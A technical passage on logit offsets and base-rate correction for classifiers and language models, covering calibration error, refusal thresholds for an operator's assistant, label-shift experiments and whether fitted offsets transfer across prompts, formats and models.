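In a two-way choice, a fixed offset never reorders inputs or makes different probabilities equal, so it discards no information and later recalibration can undo it. Sun and colleagues measure information loss by splitting a classifier's error into miscalibration and lost sharpness, meaning lost ability to tell inputs apart. In their simulated shift, correcting only for the base rate left an error of 0.026, all of it miscalibration. Recalibrating on only 100 new examples left 0.002 of miscalibration but lost 0.049 in sharpness.

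Even in a two-way choice, an offset can change which answers the model is most confident about. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 on one question and 0.55 on another. It is 60% confident in "no" on the first and 55% confident in "yes" on the second. Adding an offset of 1 to the "yes" logit makes it 64% and 77% confident in "yes". A rule that sends the less certain case to a human would pick the second question before the offset and the first after it.

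With three or more options, the ranking of inputs by one option's probability can change too. Suppose an assistant can refuse, answer or ask a clarifying question, and the operator adds 1 to the logit for refusing:

| Request | Refuse | Ask | Answer | Ask, after the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.21 |

The first request was more likely to get a clarifying question before the offset, but the second is more likely to get one after it. Raising the refusal logit lowers the probability of every other option, and by a larger proportion where refusal was already likely. The ranking of requests by refusal probability doesn't change. In general, offsets preserve the ranking of requests by one option's probability if all the other options get the same offset as each other.

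### Deciding with one score and reporting another

An operator who wants to change a model's decisions but keep its probabilities accurate can apply the offset only when making the decision, and report or store the probability computed without it. In a two-way choice, moving the decision threshold has the same effect.

Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when a single score is used for both jobs in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They estimated the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They fitted some models to the original data and others to data rebalanced so that half the cases were malignant, which they did by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones or generating synthetic malignant ones.

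Rebalancing changes the training data instead of the logits, but it should have nearly the same effect as an offset. The training set had 518 malignant and 2,177 benign cases, so making the classes equal in size should add about $\ln(2177/518) = 1.44$ to the log-odds of malignancy. On 674 other women, the rebalanced models' log-odds were 1.32 to 1.50 too high, close to this prediction, whereas the models fitted to the original data were almost exactly right on average.

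The rebalanced models were no better at ranking patients, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. At a 50% threshold, ordinary logistic regression caught 31% of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of benign ones. The rebalanced models at that threshold, and the ordinary model with its threshold lowered to 19.2% (the share of malignant cases in the training data), all caught 69% to 75% of malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of benign ones.

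The inflated probabilities could cause harm if doctors trusted them. A doctor who meant to refer patients with at least a 30% risk would also refer patients whose risk was as low as about 9%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues scored such decisions by counting the correct referrals and subtracting the unnecessary ones, weighted by how much the doctor wants to avoid them. At thresholds of 30% or more, using the rebalanced models scored worse than referring nobody.

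Reporting the unadjusted probability is the wrong choice in three situations:

- **The base rate has changed.** The reported probability should include the offset for the new base rate, and only the part that reflects costs should be left out. For the bank's assistant whose warranted refusals rose from 3% to 5%, that means reporting with an offset of 0.53 and deciding with 1.92. A request with an old probability of 0.25 then has a reported probability of 0.36 and a decision score of 0.69.
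- **The original probabilities were wrong.** An operator with labelled examples should recalibrate first. If the log-odds are all wrong by the same amount, one fitted offset corrects them, and the adjusted probability is the one to report.
- **The reader wants to know what the model will do.** If the software samples from the adjusted probabilities, they are the right ones for predicting how many requests it will refuse, even if they say little about how many it should refuse.

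### A test on typed decision models

Iqbal and colleagues tested base-rate correction on typed decision models, which return probabilities over a list of options instead of writing text. The main one, Jev, is a commercial model released in September 2026 that its vendor describes as calibrated. They also tested two open models, Tev1-4B and Nimble-9B, and the Qwen models they are based on. Jev had no known training frequencies because nobody had trained it on the test tasks, so the correction used its implicit prior.

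The five datasets covered requests to virtual assistants (CLINC150, 150 classes), requests to home assistants (HWU64, 64), financial news sentiment (FPB, 3), hateful and offensive posts (HateXplain, 3) and types of question (TREC-6, 6). On the two assistant datasets, each model chose from 18 to 22 options that always included the right one.

To simulate changes in base rates, the researchers drew 50 sets of class frequencies at random around the training frequencies and resampled the test examples to match. They chose 35 statistical tests before the main analysis, though they had already used some test data, mainly from FPB, to check their software. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found 14 significant results.

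Twenty tests compared the open models with the Qwen models they were built on. The vendor's extra training lowered Nimble's ECE by 1.2 points on CLINC150 and 4.2 on HWU64, but raised it by 9.6 points on FPB. It also lowered Nimble's Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, by 12 points on FPB. Tev1's largest gain in Macro-F1, 10 points on FPB, disappeared when both models got a more generic prompt.

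The researchers ran ten tests of whether the shifts harmed Jev's results more than those of DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on each dataset. The differences were significant only on FPB, where Jev's ECE grew by 1.7 points more and the error rate among its confident answers by 2.5 points more. The difference in ECE fell to 0.4 points when the researchers averaged over 2,000 shifts, so the 1.7-point difference depended heavily on which 50 shifts they had first drawn.

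The last five tests measured label-free correction by EM with the implicit prior. The correction lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on FPB and 1.8 on HateXplain, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated before correction. The effect was not significant on the other three. Unlike the result of the comparison with DeBERTa, these reductions recurred across five other sets of 50 shifts, at 1.7 to 2.5 points on FPB and 1.8 to 2.5 on HateXplain.

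A separate run with 200 shifts compared several corrections. The table gives Jev's average ECE:

| Dataset | No correction | EM, implicit prior | EM, true old frequencies | Exact new frequencies | Labelled recalibration, then EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| HWU64 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.051 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
| FPB | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.038 |
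| HateXplain | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
| TREC-6 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.037 |

On HateXplain, EM reduced the ECE only from 0.271 to 0.254. Even when the correction used the exact new frequencies, the ECE was still 0.183. Most of the error did not come from the shift, since Jev's ECE was 0.279 on the original test set. Jev assigned at least 90% confidence to its predictions for nearly half of the posts in that set, but only 67% of those predictions were correct. Recalibrating on 1,921 labelled posts and then running EM reduced the ECE under shift to 0.071.

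Using the true old frequencies instead of the implicit prior gave worse results on FPB and HateXplain, because EM then treats Jev's bias as a change in base rate. On FPB, Jev's average prediction for "neutral" was 41%, while 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. Alexandari and colleagues had found the same problem in image classifiers, where EM with the true frequencies could make results worse unless calibration first removed the bias towards particular classes. On unshifted data from FPB and HateXplain, EM with the implicit prior changed Jev's ECE by no more than 0.4 points, so the improvement came from correcting the shift.

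Jev gave the right answer a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset, and no finite offset can correct these errors.

An operator with enough labels could also train a different model. DeBERTa's Macro-F1 passed Jev's with 100 to 250 labels on HateXplain and 2,500 to 5,000 on HWU64, but never clearly passed it on CLINC150, even with all 14,939 labels.

### Correcting from blank inputs

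Iqbal and colleagues also tried content-free calibration, averaging each model's probabilities over "N/A", an empty input and a placeholder for a missing word. On FPB and HateXplain, this lowered the Macro-F1 of all five untuned models by 7.6 to 27.0 points. It also raised their ECE under shift; on FPB, Jev's rose from 0.107 to 0.472. Running EM afterwards didn't fix this.

On the other datasets, macro-F1 changed by less than 3 points, except for a 9.8-point loss for Nimble on TREC-6, and a few models had slightly lower ECE than with EM.

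Jev is an unfair test of the method, because it put almost all its probability on one option when the input was blank. Some of the resulting correction factors were up to a million times larger than others. But the open models lost accuracy too, possibly because a model's answer to a blank input can be sensible. "Neutral" is a reasonable label for a blank news item, and penalising the model for choosing it would make it miss sentences that are neutral.

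### What simulated shifts leave out

Resampling test examples changes how common each class is but not how the examples are worded. Label shift therefore held by construction, and Iqbal and colleagues call their results an optimistic case for base-rate correction. The experiments could not reveal failures that occur when the wording changes too.

On the two assistant datasets, the models also chose from a group of options already known to contain the right answer, an advantage that real systems lack. When a simple classifier picked the group, it picked the wrong one for 6% to 7% of requests. Every option was wrong for those requests, but the typed decision models and the Qwen models were still 70% to 84% confident on average. An offset can't supply the right answer in these cases, because it only moves probability between the listed options.

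Averages over many simulated shifts are also a poor guide to the one shift an operator will face. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of Jev's answers before the shift. Averaged over the shifts, the error rate among accepted answers hardly changed, but in one shift on HateXplain it rose by 22 points.

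## Whether an offset carries over to other prompts

People usually fit an offset on one set of prompts and then use it on others. For example, the bank might fit one on questions about cards, then open its assistant to mortgage customers or rewrite the template around each question.

### The same bias and the same goal

Suppose a model chooses between a refuse token and a respond token. Its log-odds of refusing may be lower than the log-odds that a refusal is warranted, by an amount $b$. If a missed refusal costs $k$ times as much as a false one, the best offset is

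$$\delta = b + \ln k.$$

This offset is also right for a new set of prompts if the model has the same bias $b$ on every prompt, old and new, and the same costs apply. The requirement of a constant bias is the single-decision version of the condition under which one fixed list of offsets equals the best correction.

Neither condition implies the other. If $b = 1$ and $k = 4$ on the bank's card questions, the right offset there is 2.39. On programming questions the model might have the same bias, but the two mistakes might be equally serious, so the right offset would be 1. An offset of 2.39 would make the model refuse whenever a refusal had more than a 20% chance of being warranted, when the threshold should be 50%. On mortgage questions the two mistakes might be as serious as they are on card questions, but the model's log-odds might be too high by 1. The right offset would then be 0.39,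 and an offset of 2.39 would lower the threshold from 20% to about 3%.

If the goal is a target rate instead of a cost, the offset also depends on how the probabilities are spread across the prompts. For example, a model might refuse 10% of the time on each of two sets of prompts. In set A, every prompt has a refusal probability of 0.10. In set B, a tenth of the prompts have a probability of 0.999 and the rest have 0.0001.

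| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with no offset | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal rate with an offset of ln 6 | 40% | 10.1% |
| Offset needed for a 40% rate | 1.79 | 8.52 |

An offset of $\ln 6$ quadruples the refusal rate in set A but barely changes it in set B, where the model is already almost certain about every prompt. The offset that gives set B a 40% rate would make the model refuse 99.8% of set A. The same offset can therefore have very different effects on two sets that start with the same refusal rate. An offset based on costs does carry over if the model's probabilities are right, since $\ln 4$ then gives the lowest expected cost on both sets.

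### Three ways to estimate the bias of an answer word

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from prompts with a fixed list of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the letters A to D. Researchers have developed several ways to measure a model's preference among these answers without labelled data.

Content-free calibration, which Zhao and colleagues call contextual calibration, estimates a model's preference for certain answers from inputs like "N/A". In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), with no examples in the prompt, it raised a 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, and from 47.4% to 57.4% on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type.

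A neutral input is hard to find. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task where the model classifies whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model favours the label for "answers the question". Random words drawn from the task's texts also failed on this task. Blank inputs caused similar problems for the typed decision models.

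Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues propose instead, uses real inputs. It averages each answer's log-probability over a batch of unlabelled questions, and the offset for that answer is minus this average. On each question, the software adds the offsets and picks the answer with the highest total.

Batch calibration can remove a real base rate as if it were a bias. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives "yes" log-odds of 4 on 60 questions, 1 on 30 and −3 on 10. "Yes" is then correct for about 81 of the 100. Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds, 2.4, from each question's log-odds. This changes the answer to "no" on the 30 questions in the middle, although "yes" is correct for 73% of them.

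*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems for multiple-choice questions by rearranging the options. Its method, PriDe, assumes that a letter's log-probability is the sum of the model's bias towards the letter, the model's score for the option beside it, and a constant shared by all letters. PriDe rotates the options so that each appears beside each letter once, then averages each letter's log-probabilities. The option scores add the same amount to every average, so any differences between the averages come from the letter biases.

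For example, suppose a model's preference for the label A over B doubles the odds of A, and that without this preference the model would give one answer 3 to 1 odds over the other. When the more likely answer is labelled A, the odds of A are 6. When the answers swap labels, the odds of A are 2/3. The average of $\ln 6$ and $\ln(2/3)$ is $\ln 2$, which is exactly the preference for A in log odds.

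PriDe estimates the model's preference for each option letter by moving the answers between letters on a small share of the questions, such as 5%. It then divides the model's probabilities on the remaining questions by the average preference. With four options and a 5% share, this adds 15% to the computation. The method doesn't assume that each letter is correct equally often, but it works only if the answers can move between labels. That rules out refuse and respond tokens, because their meanings can't be swapped without retraining the model.

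### Conflicting results on transfer

A model's bias toward particular answer letters can be large. Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer in MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, to the same letter. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the letter was A and fell to 41.2% when it was D.

They then estimated the preferences of 20 models on one of MMLU's four subject areas, or on the science questions in ARC, and used them to correct answers in the other areas. Averaged over the models, the correction still reduced the bias reasonably well. Accuracy fell slightly when the two areas were very different, such as humanities and ARC, so they recommend estimating the preferences again whenever the subject is likely to change.

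Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, reached a much more negative conclusion with 12 models from the Falcon, Gemma and Llama families. Their method averages each answer's log-probability over a sample in which every answer is correct equally often, then subtracts the average. It needs labels only to balance the sample. They used ten datasets, which covered yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and whether one sentence follows from another. They used three prompt formats: the question alone, with an instruction, and with an instruction and two examples.

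Each transfer test changed only the dataset, the prompt format or the model. A transfer counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction from an offset fitted on the target itself. Bias was measured by total variation distance. For example, a model that answers "no" to 70% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions has a bias of 0.20.

| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs | Average change in bias, all pairs |
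|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points | −0.025 |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10.4% | −0.02 points | +0.014 |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.06 points | +0.030 |

Offsets from another model or prompt format made the bias slightly worse on average. Transfer between two settings also worked differently in each direction. One possible reason is that a small correction reduces a large bias, while a large correction overshoots a small one. If the biases are 2 and 0.5, applying an offset of 0.5 to the first setting reduces the error from 2 to 1.5, but applying an offset of 2 to the second increases the error from 0.5 to 1.5.

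### Why the results differ

The two papers disagree about datasets but largely agree about models and prompt formats. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent letter preference even among models of the same family, and adding five examples to the prompt changed LLaMA-30B from avoiding C to favouring it.

The type of question could partly explain these results. A preference for the letter C has little reason to depend on the subject, because the letter means nothing by itself, whereas a model might lean towards a meaningful answer like "No" more on some topics than on others. Before correction, Llama-3.1-8B had a bias of 0.20 on arithmetic questions and 0.41 on reading comprehension. But questions with letter answers are also common in the negative results. Transfers between MMLU's subject areas, which PriDe handled reasonably well, make up 432 of the 912 dataset pairs, and Bhatt and Ivanova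 don't report success separately for each type of question.

The success criterion probably matters more. On MMLU there was almost no gain to preserve. For the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, fitting an offset on a subject area changed accuracy in that area by between −0.7 and +0.3 points. A gain of 0.2 points is about five questions in 2,400, so whether an offset keeps 80% of it is largely luck, and 80% of a loss is not a sensible target. A strict threshold also counts partial successes as failures. The averages imply that even the dataset transfers that failed the test raised accuracy by about 0.6 points. The PriDe results, by contrast, are averages over 20 models with no threshold.

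The estimator could matter too, because an average log-probability depends on more than bias. Suppose a model's log-odds of "yes" are +1 when "yes" is correct and −5 when "no" is correct. It gets every question right, but its average on a balanced sample is −2, so the correction adds 2. On the same dataset, the log-odds become +3 and −3, and every answer stays correct. On a second dataset, the model might have log-odds of +5 and −1, which also give correct answers. Adding 2 there turns −1 into +1, so the model now gets every "no" question wrong. PriDe's rotation cancels differences like this if its assumptions hold.

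The two estimators perform similarly when no transfer is involved. On MMLU, Bhatt and Ivanova's method reduced the letter bias of four Llama 2 models by 35% to 78%, and PriDe reduced it by 41% to 76%. Neither paper tested both methods on the same transfers, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the estimators.

PriDe's benefits also vary between datasets when no offset is transferred. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested PriDe on newer models in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on ARC from 73.0% to 79.1%. On JudgeBench, where the model picks the better of two answers, it raised accuracy from 35.0% to 49.1%, which is still no better than guessing. The share of pairs for which the model made the same choice in both orders fell from 34.8% to 16.2%. Training the model to give consistent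 answers when the options move, which the paper proposes instead, raised JudgeBench accuracy to 57.1% and the share of consistent choices to 58.3%.

### New questions in the same format

An offset can carry over to prompts with different content when the format and the answer words stay the same. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) tested this in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, using logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". They fixed the offset for one answer at zero and chose the other two so that the model gave each answer to about a third of a set of unlabelled problems. They then applied the same offsets to problems that differed from the first set, for example in vocabulary.

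Before the correction, Qwen3.5-9B answered "unknown" to 999 of 1,000 problems with new vocabulary. In one case where the correct answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". The offset added 3.25 to the score for "true", making it the highest. Across the whole set, the correction fixed 371 answers and made 102 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 33.3% to 60.2%. On ProofWriter, which states logic problems in ordinary English, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B gained much less on the new vocabulary, from 33.3% to 38.1%. Just 25 unlabelled problems were enough to fit useful offsets.

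These tests favoured transfer because each answer was correct about equally often in both the old and the new problems. The target of giving each answer a third of the time therefore suited both sets by design, and the large gains suggest that the bias was similar too. If 80% of the new problems had been undecidable, offsets with that target would have removed many correct "unknown" answers.

### Small changes of format

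Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can reverse a model's bias towards a label. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models labelled examples followed by a new sentence to classify, and varied the label words and the order of the examples. In one test, the models had to label positive film reviews "ancient" and negative ones "modern". When positive and negative examples alternated, three of the models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the same examples were grouped by label, all five models mostly answered "modern". An offset fitted to make "ancient" less likely in the alternating order would have worsened the bias in the grouped order. Adding a space after "Answer:" at the end of the prompt also reversed the bias.

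The same experiments show that a bias can be nearly constant within one format. With eight examples in the prompt, 45 combinations of model and label words had collapsed, meaning that the model gave nearly every sentence the same answer. Subtracting the batch average restored the balance between the two answers in all 45 and accuracy in 36. Contextual calibration restored the balance in only 16. In a four-way version of the task with news stories, the batch average repaired 824 of 894 collapsed settings and contextual calibration repaired 49. However, Guo and Yuan calculated each batch average from the same sentences they corrected, so these results don't show whether an average from one batch would work on another.

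Three of the five models were diffusion models, which start with blank positions and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Guo and Yuan added the contextual-calibration offset to these models' logits at every pass. It cleanly repaired only four of 96 settings, though not all 96 had collapsed. In one setting that had not collapsed, it cut the share of "safe" answers from 60% to 23%. Contextual calibration had already failed on most collapsed settings when applied to a single pass, so the repeated passes may not be the main cause of the poor results.

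The evidence suggests that an offset is more likely to keep working when the topic changes than when the prompt format or model changes. All of it comes from short answers on benchmarks, so the pattern may not hold for refusals in long conversations.

### Offsets that follow the examples in the prompt

Some systems choose new examples for every question, usually ones that resemble it. The bias then changes from question to question, so one fixed offset can't correct it. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, calculate new offsets from the examples.

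An example shifts the model's later answers more if the model gave the example's label a low probability just before reading it, and the shift is usually towards that label. The method records the labels' log-probabilities at that point in each example, with a sign that marks which label was correct, and feeds the sequence to a small network that outputs one offset per answer. Tan and colleagues train this network on labelled questions.

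Over eight datasets, the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models rose as follows:

| Method | Offsets | Gain, 3B model | Gain, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Fixed | 2.40 points | 1.41 points |
| Batch calibration, repeated for each question | Vary with the examples | 1.85 points | 1.40 points |
| Surprise Calibration | Vary with the examples | 4.59 points | 3.54 points |

Batch calibration did no better with a separate estimate for each question than with fixed offsets, and the separate estimates require running the model many more times. Surprise Calibration avoids the extra runs but needs labelled data, which may explain part of its advantage. A method that used labels to fit fixed offsets gained 2.66 and 2.20 points, so labels alone don't account for all of it. Surprise Calibration still gives the same offsets to two questions with the same examples, so it can't correct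 a bias that depends on the question itself.

### Corrections that rescale as well as shift

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, divide a model's error into a base-rate part, which an offset can remove, and a part that varies with the input. Their method, Supervised Calibration, approximates the second part by also multiplying the log-odds by a fitted number. If $m_c$ is the model's log-odds for class $c$ against a reference class, the corrected log-odds are

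$$L_c = w_c\,m_c + b_c.$$

An ordinary offset fixes $w_c$ at 1. A value between 0 and 1 makes the model less confident, and a negative value reverses its preferences. In a two-class example, a model is right 30% of the time. Moving its threshold raises accuracy to only 50%, but also reversing its decisions raises it to 80%.

The method trains on the labelled examples already in the prompt. It puts some of them in a shorter prompt, has the model classify the others, and fits $w_c$ and $b_c$ to the results. Across nine datasets and three models, its macro-F1 was on average 11.1 points higher than with no correction and 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration. Part of this gain comes from fitting the offset to labels, since a version with $w_c$ fixed at 1 also beat the older methods.

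The most striking gain was on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment from very negative to very positive. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, while the other methods reached 25%. Gundem and colleagues attribute this to reversed decisions, citing the fitted values for "negative" against "very negative", $w = -0.19$ and $b = -1.29$. The corrected model predicts "negative" over "very negative" only if the original log-odds are below −6.8. Above that threshold it predicts "very negative", so for this pair the correction mostly overrides the model's original prediction instead of reversing it.

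A fitted multiplier also has to carry over to new prompts, and a wrong one can do more damage than a wrong offset. If a model ranks prompts backwards on one topic and correctly on another, a negative multiplier fitted on the first topic would reverse good decisions on the second.

### Answers with several tokens

Transfer is harder to judge when an answer has more than one token. "Very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so an offset on that token can't separate them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, correct the whole label instead. They take the geometric mean of the label's token probabilities, because multiplying them would penalize long labels, and divide it by the label's geometric mean on inputs with no content.

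With five examples in the prompt, contextual calibration with an adjustment for label length raised Llama-3.1-8B's average macro-F1 over eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with labels such as "card delivery estimate", macro-F1 rose from 37.8 to 59.5. Without the length adjustment, contextual calibration lowered the average to 15.4 because it overcorrected in favour of long labels.

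The method can make results worse. On AG News, macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 78.0, and on SST-5 from 42.3 to 38.2. Both datasets have few labels, and the examples in the prompt already covered those labels. Guo and Yuan tried the adjustment for length, without the division, on 15 collapsed settings, and it repaired none of them.

### A test before moving an offset

Before the bank relies on its offset for mortgage questions with a new template, it can test the offset on four sets of prompts that it didn't use for fitting, one for each combination of old or new topics with the old or new template. The sets that change only the topics or only the template show which change causes a failure.

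1. Fit the offset on the original prompts, then fix it. Decide in advance how much worse each result may be on the new prompts.

2. Run the unadjusted model on each set and record its probability of refusing. If the refusal depends on one token, the odds rule converts these to adjusted probabilities, and their average is the expected refusal rate. This step needs no labels, and it would immediately reveal the difference between sets A and B.

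3. Have staff label a random sample from each set according to whether a refusal is warranted. Count missed refusals and false refusals separately, with no offset, with the transferred offset and with an offset fitted on other labelled prompts from the same set. Report the differences in percentage points, since a percentage of a tiny gain means little.

4. Calculate ECE on the probabilities that the bank will report, without the part of the offset that reflects costs. Sort the prompts into bins by their probability of refusal, not by confidence in the top answer.

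5. Shuffle the adjusted decisions among the prompts, keeping the number of refusals the same, and count the errors again. Yan and colleagues used this check to make sure that their offsets did more than produce the right number of each answer. If the real decisions are no better than the shuffled ones, the offset has matched the rate without refusing the right prompts.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 5% of requests warrant refusal, 1,000 random prompts contain only about 50 of them, and a measured miss rate of 20% could be wrong by 11 points either way. The bank can label extra prompts that seem likely to warrant refusal, but must then give them less weight when calculating the overall refusal rate and ECE.

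The bins from step 4 also help show what to do if the offset fails. If the log-odds are wrong by about the same amount in every bin, a new fixed offset will correct them. If the amount differs between topics or templates, each needs its own offset. If refusals are warranted no more often in the high bins than in the low ones, the log-odds don't separate requests that warrant refusal from those that don't, and no fixed offset will help.
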